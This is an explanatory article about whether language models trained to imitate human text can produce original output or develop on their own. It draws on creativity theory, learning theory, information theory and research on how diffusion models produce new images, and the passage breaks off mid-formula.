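# Whether AI systems trained to imitate human conversation can think originally or evolve on their own

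## What a conversation-imitating system is, and what originality and autonomy mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that converse with people in writing. Each runs on a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of these weights by training the network to predict text that people wrote. Many people conclude that such a system can only rearrange the text it was trained on, and that it cannot develop further without human help. Ada Lovelace voiced a version of the doubt about originality in 1843, and Alan Turing replied to her in 1950. "Original" and "evolve" each have several meanings, and people who disagree about whether machines can be original or evolve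 often have different meanings in mind.

### From predicting text to holding a conversation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

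Training resembles a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. A player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after every miss. A language model plays with real text, and after each guess the training program nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a little more probability. The score that training lowers is the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

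$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_t$ are the tokens so far, $w_{t+1}$ is the token that actually follows, and $N$ is the number of predictions. With natural logarithms, the example model's loss is −log 0.44, about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and −log 0.08, about 2.53, if it is "that". The average of the two is about 1.67. If training raises the probability of "all" to 0.60, the loss for that token falls to about 0.51.

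A loss of zero is out of reach because people do not all continue a sentence in the same way. If half of the texts with this phrase continued with "all" and half with "the", a model would get the lowest average loss by giving each word a probability of 0.5. Training therefore aims to match the training distribution, the pattern of probabilities from which the examples are treated as drawn, rather than any single text. Imitation training here means adjusting a model so that its outputs match examples from people, with no other measure of success. Truth affects the loss only where it helps prediction, though it often does. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model has to learn some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is" and some literary history to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*.

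Developers apply this procedure to enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It can already answer some questions, because answers are likely to follow questions. If the text is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", then "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after that. But a base model may also continue a question with more questions, if a page containing that question would probably continue that way.

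To turn the model into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, each with a request and a good response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a test of whether one can tell which texts a model trained on, describes this stage for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose published fine-tuning set holds 939,344 prompts. It explains that the loss is the same next-token loss as before. The model is still imitating, but now it imitates a helpful assistant instead of the web at large. Most developers then train the model on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

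In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, an evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. A high-scoring attempt may be something no one has written before.

The order of the stages is not fixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that one version of the later Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no training on example conversations in between. People also don't write all the examples. Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data for the later stages, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The phrase "trained to imitate human conversation" is therefore an exact description of fine-tuning on people's replies, but only a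 loose description of a finished chatbot.

### Chance and temperature

A program could always choose the most likely token, but developers rarely use this method because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the text comes out generic and repetitive, and the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Picking tokens at random, strictly according to the model's probabilities, produces weird sentences instead. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that the program often picks one.

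The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, $T$. The network first gives every token a raw score $u_i$, and the probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{u_i}$. The program divides each score by $T$ before this step. Since $e^{u_i/T}$ equals $(e^{u_i})^{1/T}$, that amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the results again add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

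If three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then at $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2 and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum of 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

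Temperature never changes the ranking, so option C stays last at every setting. Raising the temperature doesn't improve option C, but does make the system choose it more often.

### What counts as original

Unexpectedness alone does not make an output creative. Immanuel Kant observed that "there can be original nonsense", and psychologists now use a standard definition, set out by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger in 2012, under which creativity requires both originality and effectiveness. "Effective" here means useful, valuable or suited to the task. Some philosophers dispute the effectiveness requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too fast to torture them. The device fails at its purpose and has no other value, but Hills and Bird would still call it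 creative.

Kim and Runco acknowledge in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the definition is also hard to quantify. A simple average of the two parts gives a score of one half to a string of random letters with full marks for originality and none for effectiveness. They propose a weighted geometric mean, a kind of average based on multiplication, so a zero on either part gives a zero overall.

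The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes an idea that is new to whoever produced it from an idea that nobody in history had before. She calls these psychological and historical creativity; for machines, "new to the system" and "new to the world" are plainer terms. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl was creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Boden argues that to understand how minds come up with ideas, we need to explain newness to the producer, and that newness to the world is a special case of it.

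Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, apply these ideas to language models. They require only that an answer be new to the system, arguing that newness to the world is nearly impossible to confirm for most problems. The exceptions are problems such as open conjectures in mathematics, which are known to be unsolved and whose proposed solutions can be checked. They measure originality as the distance in meaning between an answer and a reference set of answers, and effectiveness as a quality score. They count a system as creative if it reliably gives answers that pass on both measures and differ from each other.

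This is workable but looser than Boden's idea. An answer can differ greatly from a model's usual answers and still come directly from its training text. A model trained on text that included *Macbeth* might score well on distance for likening sleep to knitting, but the comparison would not be new to the world or, in Boden's sense, to the model. The girl's case depends on her not having read the play. Showing that a model trained on much of the web had not seen the comparison would require searching its training data, which most companies do not publish.

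Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used that freedom when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner".
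- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms until August Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring.

Less radical forms of creativity are still valuable. Boden holds that even great scientists and artists mostly explore, and that Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces that a few rare transformations had opened. The border between exploration and transformation is also blurred, since any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins goes further and treats transformation as a higher level of exploration, in which the search is through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves all the starting rules unchanged,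 while transformation alters at least one.

A computer can pair up stored ideas "till kingdom come", she writes, but it is difficult to pick out the few pairs worth keeping. In 2009 she considered combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI, because programs lacked the rich store of knowledge that lets a person see why sleep and knitting belong together.

### Whether the process matters

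So far the test applies only to the thing produced, and many philosophers think that is not enough. Berys Gaut imagines someone who stumbles in a studio and knocks pots of paint onto a canvas, accidentally forming a beautiful and original picture. The picture passes the standard definition, but the person was lucky rather than creative. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, conclude that nothing counts as creative unless the right kind of process produced it. One of their arguments is that "creative" is a term of praise, and people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for.

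Scholars disagree about which process is the right kind. The most popular candidate, which *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls the Intentional Agency Condition, is that the creator must act on goals it consciously represents and desires. Others require understanding, imagination or curiosity. Maria Kronfeldner proposes a less demanding condition, that the creator must not have copied the idea. Newton meets it even if Leibniz discovered calculus first, because Newton worked it out for himself. For a machine, some of these conditions are much easier to test than others. Researchers can look for copying by searching the training text, at least where the developer has released it, but no comparable search would show whether a model consciously wanted anything.

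The definition Runco co-wrote in 2012 mentions no process, but he has since argued that AI is capable only of "pseudo-creativity". Pearson and colleagues disagree and would drop the intention requirement. They argue in part that people increasingly speak of AI as creative, citing a sharp rise since about 2017 in the phrase "creative AI" in Google's collection of digitised books. This is weak evidence, and they concede that some of the sentences containing the phrase may deny that AI is creative. A defender of the requirement can also say that people who call AI creative are treating software as a person.

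They propose that creativity is an ability, an internal organisation that would also produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances. The person who stumbled fails this test too, because a second stumble would probably make a mess. On this view, intentions are one kind of evidence for the ability, and there can be others.

Boden separates the question of whether a computer can produce work that looks creative from the question of whether it would "really" be creative. The first is factual, and one can answer it by building the program. The second is philosophical, and she sees no clear answer to it. "Can it think originally?" mixes the two, because "originally" can describe the result while "think" describes the internal process.

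### What "evolving on its own" could mean

"Evolve autonomously" is even vaguer, because it covers at least four abilities: learning after release, improving from data the system generates itself, generating new problems indefinitely, and redesigning itself. A system can have one without the others. The degree of autonomy in each also depends on how much people still do, such as choosing the data, setting the test, or deciding when to start and stop.

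A system learns after release if what happens to it this month changes how it behaves next month. Ordinary conversation does not change a language model in this way. A model will often perform a new task better if a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. But Jurafsky and Martin stress that this does not change the model's weights. They add that examples with wrong answers can still help, so the examples seem to convey mainly the task and its format. Lasting learning requires a place to store what was learned, either in updated weights or in saved notes that the software adds to later prompts, and a way to decide what to keep.

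A model improves from self-made data when training on material it produced raises its later performance. Machine-made text is already an ordinary part of training, as in Olmo 3's training, although people designed that process. The model mainly needs a filter that separates better output from worse, because a model trained on everything it wrote would just imitate itself. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* notes that Olmo 3's developers removed problems the model already solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them.

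Somebody also has to come up with the problems. BACON, a family of programs that researchers began in the 1970s, rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. Its makers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Critics objected that the great step in physics had been to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all, and Boden agrees that the programs were "spoon-fed" their questions. A system that generates new problems without end, a property close to what researchers call open-endedness, must avoid problems that are trivial or too hard for it to solve, and it needs some standard for judging which ones are worth the effort.

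In the most literal sense, a system evolves by redesigning itself. Programs that alter their own rules have existed for decades. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a program's rules, keeps the best variants and uses them as parents of the next generation. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims used one to produce pictures that often bore no visible resemblance to their parents. A person still chose which pictures would breed, because Sims did not know which visual qualities to tell the program to prefer. To redesign itself, a language model would need a way to change its own code or training method, enough computing power to build the new version, and an automated test of whether that version is better than the old one.

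## The argument that imitation can only recombine

The claim that an imitator can only rearrange its examples rests on several different arguments, about programming, meaning, probability, geometry and information. A reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. The argument is that because a machine carries out instructions its programmers already understand, anything original in the result came from the programmers.

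Lovelace thought the engine could work out formulas that nobody had worked out before, provided a person supplied the series of operations. One of her examples was the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its disturbances, and only 101 of them agreed exactly in sign and size from one calculation to another. She expected the engine to prevent mistakes in the working, which were the most common cause of such disagreement.

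This premise fits language models poorly, because developers know how to order the training but not the behaviour it produces. They write the training program, but nobody writes the weights, and nobody could have written down the rules by which a trained network finishes a paragraph about the French Revolution.

Turing (1950) had learning machines in mind when he answered Lovelace. He proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. He also answered two variants of her objection, the first being that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second variant is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He expected critics to say that the creative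 act was then his own and not the machine's, and he answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether a machine, a book or another person causes the surprise.

Surprise is still a weak test, since nonsense can be surprising. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers. His comparison of minds to atomic piles better captures what people want from an original thinker. In most minds an idea dies away, like a neutron in a pile below the critical size, but in a few it leads to a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could also be "supercritical", and admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view.

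In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a test because they thought programs built to pass for human in conversation had succeeded only through tricks. Roughly, a system passes their test if its human architect cannot explain how it produced an output. Vice's summary of the test adds that the output cannot be a hardware fluke and that the system must be able to repeat the process behind it.

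The result of the test depends on how strictly one reads "account for". Developers cannot trace how billions of weights led to a particular sentence, so on a strict reading a language model passes with nearly everything it writes, including passages it copied. On a loose reading, "we trained it to predict text" accounts for every output, and no language model can pass. The result also depends on what the architect knows, so a better tool for inspecting networks could mean that an output once judged original no longer qualifies.

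### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper is about the problems with ever larger language models, such as energy use, the biases of web text, and datasets too big to document. They call a language model a stochastic parrot because they see it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They argue that training supplies only form, while meaning links form to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They conclude that the model's text has no meaning until a reader supplies one.

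Even if all of this is right, the text can still be new, because stitching sequences together produces new sequences. Whether a text is new or correct doesn't depend on whether its producer meant anything by it. A proof checker checks only the form of a proof, and in 2026 such programs accepted AI systems' proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades.

An earlier thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller does address novelty. An octopus taps a cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. This is a testable prediction about new situations. Current chatbots can answer that question, though a defender of the argument can reply that the situation is not new to them, because their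 training data includes a great deal about bears.

### Sentences that are not in the data

A more mathematical argument uses the support of a distribution, the set of things it gives a probability above zero. A text that is absent from the data is outside the support of the data's distribution, so a model that matched that distribution perfectly would never produce it.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that everything a model produces is "a recombination or interpolation of patterns already present" in what it learned. A task lies beyond their "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or information from after the training date.

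The support argument confuses the finite list of texts in the training set with the training distribution, which includes sentences that nobody happened to write down. A model that matched the list exactly would give probability zero to any new sentence, and its loss on that sentence would be infinite, since −log 0 is infinite. Developers check for this kind of failure by measuring the loss on text they kept out of training.

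A standard language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, because $e^{u_i}$ is positive for every raw score $u_i$. Every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. That alone proves little, because random typing also has some chance of producing any text. A better test of originality is whether the model gives much of its probability to sensible text that was not in its training data.

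A rough count shows that a fluent model that spreads its choices over the sensible options will almost always write sequences of twenty tokens that are not in its training data. Suppose only ten tokens would make sense at each step. There are then $10^{20}$ sensible sequences of twenty tokens. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, roughly as long as Llama 3.1's, contains at most 15 trillion different sequences of that length, or one in about 6.7 million of the sensible ones.

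Kimuya and colleagues also offer experimental evidence. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write programs that generate data for a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They first gave it only the nominal voltages and currents, then the full experimental procedure. In readings from a real circuit, the typical deviation from Ohm's law was about 0.006 ohms, because voltage and current measurements each carry their own noise. In the model's first dataset, it was about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. In the second, every voltage stayed below 0.3 volts, the level at which the diodes start to take effect.

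These are real failures, but the proposed explanation doesn't fit them well. Adding independent noise to simulated readings is a standard technique that the training data almost certainly covered, so a gap in the data can't be why the model left it out. The theory is also hard to refute. Kimuya and colleagues require anyone who claims a model has crossed the horizon to show a fundamental change in its design, and they don't accept better scores on tasks inside the horizon as evidence. A critic could then dismiss any success by saying that the task must have been inside the horizon.

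### Valid new strings from examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked whether examples alone can teach a learner to produce valid strings it has not seen. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. In their game, an adversary secretly picks one language, $K$, from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and is never told whether that string belongs to $K$.

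The list of candidates may be infinite, as long as one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that there is an algorithm that succeeds for every such list. Writing $S_t$ for the examples up to step $t$ and $a_t$ for the learner's output, there is always some finite step $t^*$ such that

$$a_t \in K \setminus S_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*$$

In words, from that step on every output is both valid and new.

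A numerical example shows how this is possible. Suppose the candidates are all evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a first member and some endless in both directions. If the learner sees 7 and 12, the spacing must divide 5, so 17, 22, 27 and so on must belong to $K$. The learner can name new members forever without finding out what $K$ is. If the adversary keeps revealing lower numbers, no finite set of examples settles whether $K$ has a first member. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples is impossible in general, so producing valid strings is easier than working out the rule behind them.

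With other lists, the candidates that fit the examples may have no unseen string in common, and the learner has to guess. In the proof, the learner at step $t$ looks at the first $t$ candidates, takes the last critical one and outputs an unseen string from it. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. If a candidate ahead of $K$ lacks some string of $K$, it is ruled out when the adversary reveals that string. After finitely many steps, every remaining candidate ahead of $K$ contains all of $K$, so $K$ is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must then lie inside $K$. Once $t$ is large enough, the learner's output therefore always belongs to $K$, though the learner has no way to detect when this point has come.

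The theorem refutes the general claim that examples cannot support anything beyond themselves. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan did not prove that chatbots work this way. They assume that $K$ is on the list, that the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, and that every example is correct, whereas web text is full of mistakes. There is also no bound on $t^*$, so *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a different model that counts examples and computing time. Finally, the new strings all belong to a set that was on the list from the start, so generating them is what Boden calls exploration rather than transformation.

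The learner stays inside $K$ by moving to smaller and smaller candidates, so it may end up producing strings from only a narrow part of $K$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same few answers to an open question. They compare the invalid strings of the early steps with hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods. They did not settle how much breadth a learner must give up for validity.

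*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes progress on this question. For any ranking of the strings of $K$, for instance by importance, some eventually valid learner covers at least half of the ranking in the long run. No learner can guarantee more in general, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. With nine outputs for every example, this fraction rises to nine tenths. Covering every region of $K$ is harder. For some lists, even when the strings lie along a single line, an adversary can leave every eventually valid learner with ever larger stretches of $K$ in which it produces almost nothing. These are worst cases against an adversary, and learners may do better on ordinary text.

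### Between the data points

According to the interpolation argument, a neural network fits a smooth function to its training examples, and this function is reliable only between them. On this view, original ideas lie outside that region, so the network cannot reach them. The usual definition of "between" uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Kimuya and colleagues use this definition for the first condition of their novelty horizon.

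Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, replied that almost nothing falls inside the hull when it takes many numbers to describe each item. They cite a theorem about $N$ random points in a ball with $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lands inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ is above the following threshold, and to 0 if it is below:

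$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

The threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about $6 \times 10^{27}$ for 200. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary. Shrinking a disc's radius by a tenth leaves 81% of its area, but doing the same to a 100-dimensional ball leaves only $0.9^{100}$ of its volume, or about 0.003%.

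One could object that the relevant hull is in the network's internal description of an image, not in the raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a trained image network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
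|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small pictures) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Image networks classify such test pictures well, so they routinely succeed outside the hull. This defeats the argument in its literal form, but being outside the hull is no great achievement, since even another ordinary photograph of a cat is outside it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model handles new data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also places test images outside the hull, but describes the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". A critic can therefore make a better claim, that models get worse as they move further from their data. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how one measures distance.

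A model that only interpolated would still produce new things. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of an adversary who hides a convex region and reveals a few of its points. The learner can't work out the region's shape, but it can generate infinitely many new points in the region by staying inside the convex hull of the revealed points.

### Information and computation

The information argument relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be some facts about the world, $Y$ the training data and $Z$ a model's output. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

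$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss and is right nine times in ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. If a second person passes the report on and also gets it wrong one time in ten, the final version is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. Rewriting the report cannot restore the information the witness lost. A similar loss contributes to model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy. But the inequality's limit depends on all the data together, not any single author, so it doesn't show that an imitator cannot surpass its teachers.

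Applied to language models, the argument is that a model's output is a function of its training data and some random numbers, and that no such function carries more information about the world than the data does. The output would therefore contain nothing new. Both premises are true of a model that works alone, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a result can be new to everyone without adding information in this sense.

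Mathematics shows the gap clearly. Let $Y$ be a set of axioms and $Z$ the answer to a question that the axioms settle. The uncertainty that remains about $Z$ for someone who knows $Y$ is

$$H(Z \mid Y) = 0$$

By this measure, no theorem proved from those axioms has added any information to them. Likewise, the number $2^{67}-1$ completely determines its factors. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not prime, but he did not find the factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903. In information theory, finding them added no information, because the theory does not measure the work needed to compute them from the number.

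Turing had identified this mistake in his reply to Lovelace. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone to the assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. People who assume this, he wrote, see no virtue in "the mere working out of consequences".

The inequality does prevent a system from learning facts from its training data if they left no trace there. Studying textbooks, for example, cannot reveal the noise in a particular sensor on a particular day. This part of Kimuya and colleagues' argument is sound, and it applies equally to a physicist who never enters the laboratory. A system can get past the limit by collecting new data, for example by running an experiment and reading the result, because its information about the world then no longer comes only from its training text.

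### Which recombinations are out of reach

Someone could accept all these replies and still say that a language model's output is only recombination. This is true in the sense that English texts recombine 26 letters, proofs recombine symbols and rules of inference, and Kekulé's benzene ring put familiar atoms into a familiar shape. But human thought is also recombination in this sense, so the claim does not distinguish a language model from a person.

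The claim becomes testable when someone specifies which recombinations a system cannot produce and how to recognise one. In cryptography, for example, a digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can easily produce. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a certain kind of signature scheme is secure, some languages are impossible to imitate in a reasonable amount of computing time, even for a learner with several kinds of powerful help. Intuitively, someone who has seen a million signed messages still cannot sign a new one. The learner is limited by computing power, since with unlimited time it could try every possible signature until one passed the check.

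People can't forge these signatures either. None of the arguments, from Lovelace's to the data processing inequality, shows a similar limit on what people can create, such as proofs, melodies and experimental designs. One has to run the systems and check their output to find out whether they can create these things too.

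## How imitation training yields outputs that were never in the data

A neural network that fitted its training examples perfectly would only reproduce them. Real networks produce new outputs, so something must prevent them from fitting perfectly. Researchers have studied this most closely in image generators, where they can write the perfect fit as a formula and compare its output with the images that trained networks produce.

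### Why a perfect fit would only copy

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the network's estimates. This is also imitation training, because the network is scored only on how closely its estimates match the original pictures.

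Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the perfect version of this procedure as a guessing game. At each step, the perfect denoiser works out how likely each training picture is to be the one under the noise. It then moves the current picture towards the average of all the training pictures, weighted by those probabilities. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of training picture $\varphi$, when the current picture is $x$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, is

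$$W(\varphi \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\varphi\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{\varphi'} e^{-\|x-\varphi'\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose each picture is a single pixel and the training set has two of them, black (−1) and white (+1). If the current value is 0.2 and the variance is 1, white gets a weight of 0.60 and black 0.40. At a variance of 0.1, white gets 0.98. White's larger weight also pulls the pixel closer to white, which raises that weight further. With full-sized pictures, the same feedback produces an exact copy of one training picture.

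Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model must come from its failure to meet its training objective. The hard part is explaining why this failure produces sensible new pictures rather than incoherent ones.

### The patch mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation relies on inductive biases, which are limits and preferences built into a network before it sees any data. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. These networks have two relevant biases. Locality means the change to each pixel depends only on the pixels around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats an edge in the top left corner like an edge anywhere else. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under each limit.

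| Limits on the network | What the best possible denoiser produces |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training pictures |
| Equivariance only | Training pictures shifted to other positions |
| Locality only | Mixtures of patches from different pictures, each patch in its original position |
| Both | Mixtures of patches from any picture, in any position |

Locality makes new pictures possible because distant parts of a picture can match patches from different training pictures. The result is a patch mosaic, in which every pixel has the colour of the central pixel of some training patch, and the pixels around it resemble that patch more than any other.

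The simplest case has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a denoiser whose input for each pixel is the 3×3 patch centred on it. In a finished picture, each pixel must then have the majority colour of its patch. Many pictures satisfy this rule. For example, a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around can be divided into 16 pairs of adjacent columns, with each pair coloured black or white. Every pixel then shares its colour with at least six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself. There are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, such striped pictures, including the two in the training set.

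To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. They had to fit only the patch size, which shrinks as the noise disappears. For the best-predicted network on each of four datasets (digits, clothing, small colour photographs and faces), the median $r^2$ between the pictures was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages each pixel depends on a region less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

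The match is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the input influence every other part. On 100 pictures from one such network, the median $r^2$ was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. Current language models depend heavily on attention, and they appear creative without using locality and equivariance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025). The physicist Giulio Biroli told the magazine that the theory was very important but "not the whole story".

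### Training time, data and design

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin, Biroli and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey pictures of faces and checked during training whether they were copying them. One network began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures it had. It began to copy after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which is 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures and 3 million with 10,000. A developer who stops training between these two points gets new faces, even from a network large enough to memorise the pictures. The researchers attribute the delay to networks learning the smooth overall shape of the data before the sharp details that distinguish one example from the next.

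Others attribute locality to the data. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lukoianov and colleagues calculated a very simple denoiser directly from the correlations between pixels. This denoiser used nearby pixels for natural photographs and distant ones for aligned faces, much as trained networks do. Invisibly small edits to the training pictures also changed which pixels a trained network relied on.

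Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the data nor locality is enough. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard variant, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it again, drew fairly realistic new faces. A variant with four shrinking steps mostly copied the training faces, and one with two drew distorted faces. A variant with less capacity drew blurred faces, although each pixel depended on as large a region as in the standard variant. The distorted and blurred faces were all new too. A network draws good new faces only if its biases suit the subject, and here people had chosen the settings that worked.

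*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) reports that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, even if they trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset. This suggests that the new pictures are not simply accidents of one training run. Two networks with no training picture in common can produce nearly the same new face, which is hard to explain if the face is a collage of particular photographs. The patch theory can account for it if both parts of the dataset contain similar patches.

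### From pixels to tokens

The brightness of a pixel can take in-between values, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the patch theory to data of this kind. In their main setting, noise replaces some tokens with random ones. The best local, equivariant denoiser compares the noisy patch with every training patch and counts the mismatched tokens, $d$. Each training patch then gets a weight proportional to

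$$e^{-\beta d}, \qquad \beta = \log\left(1 + \frac{\alpha K}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

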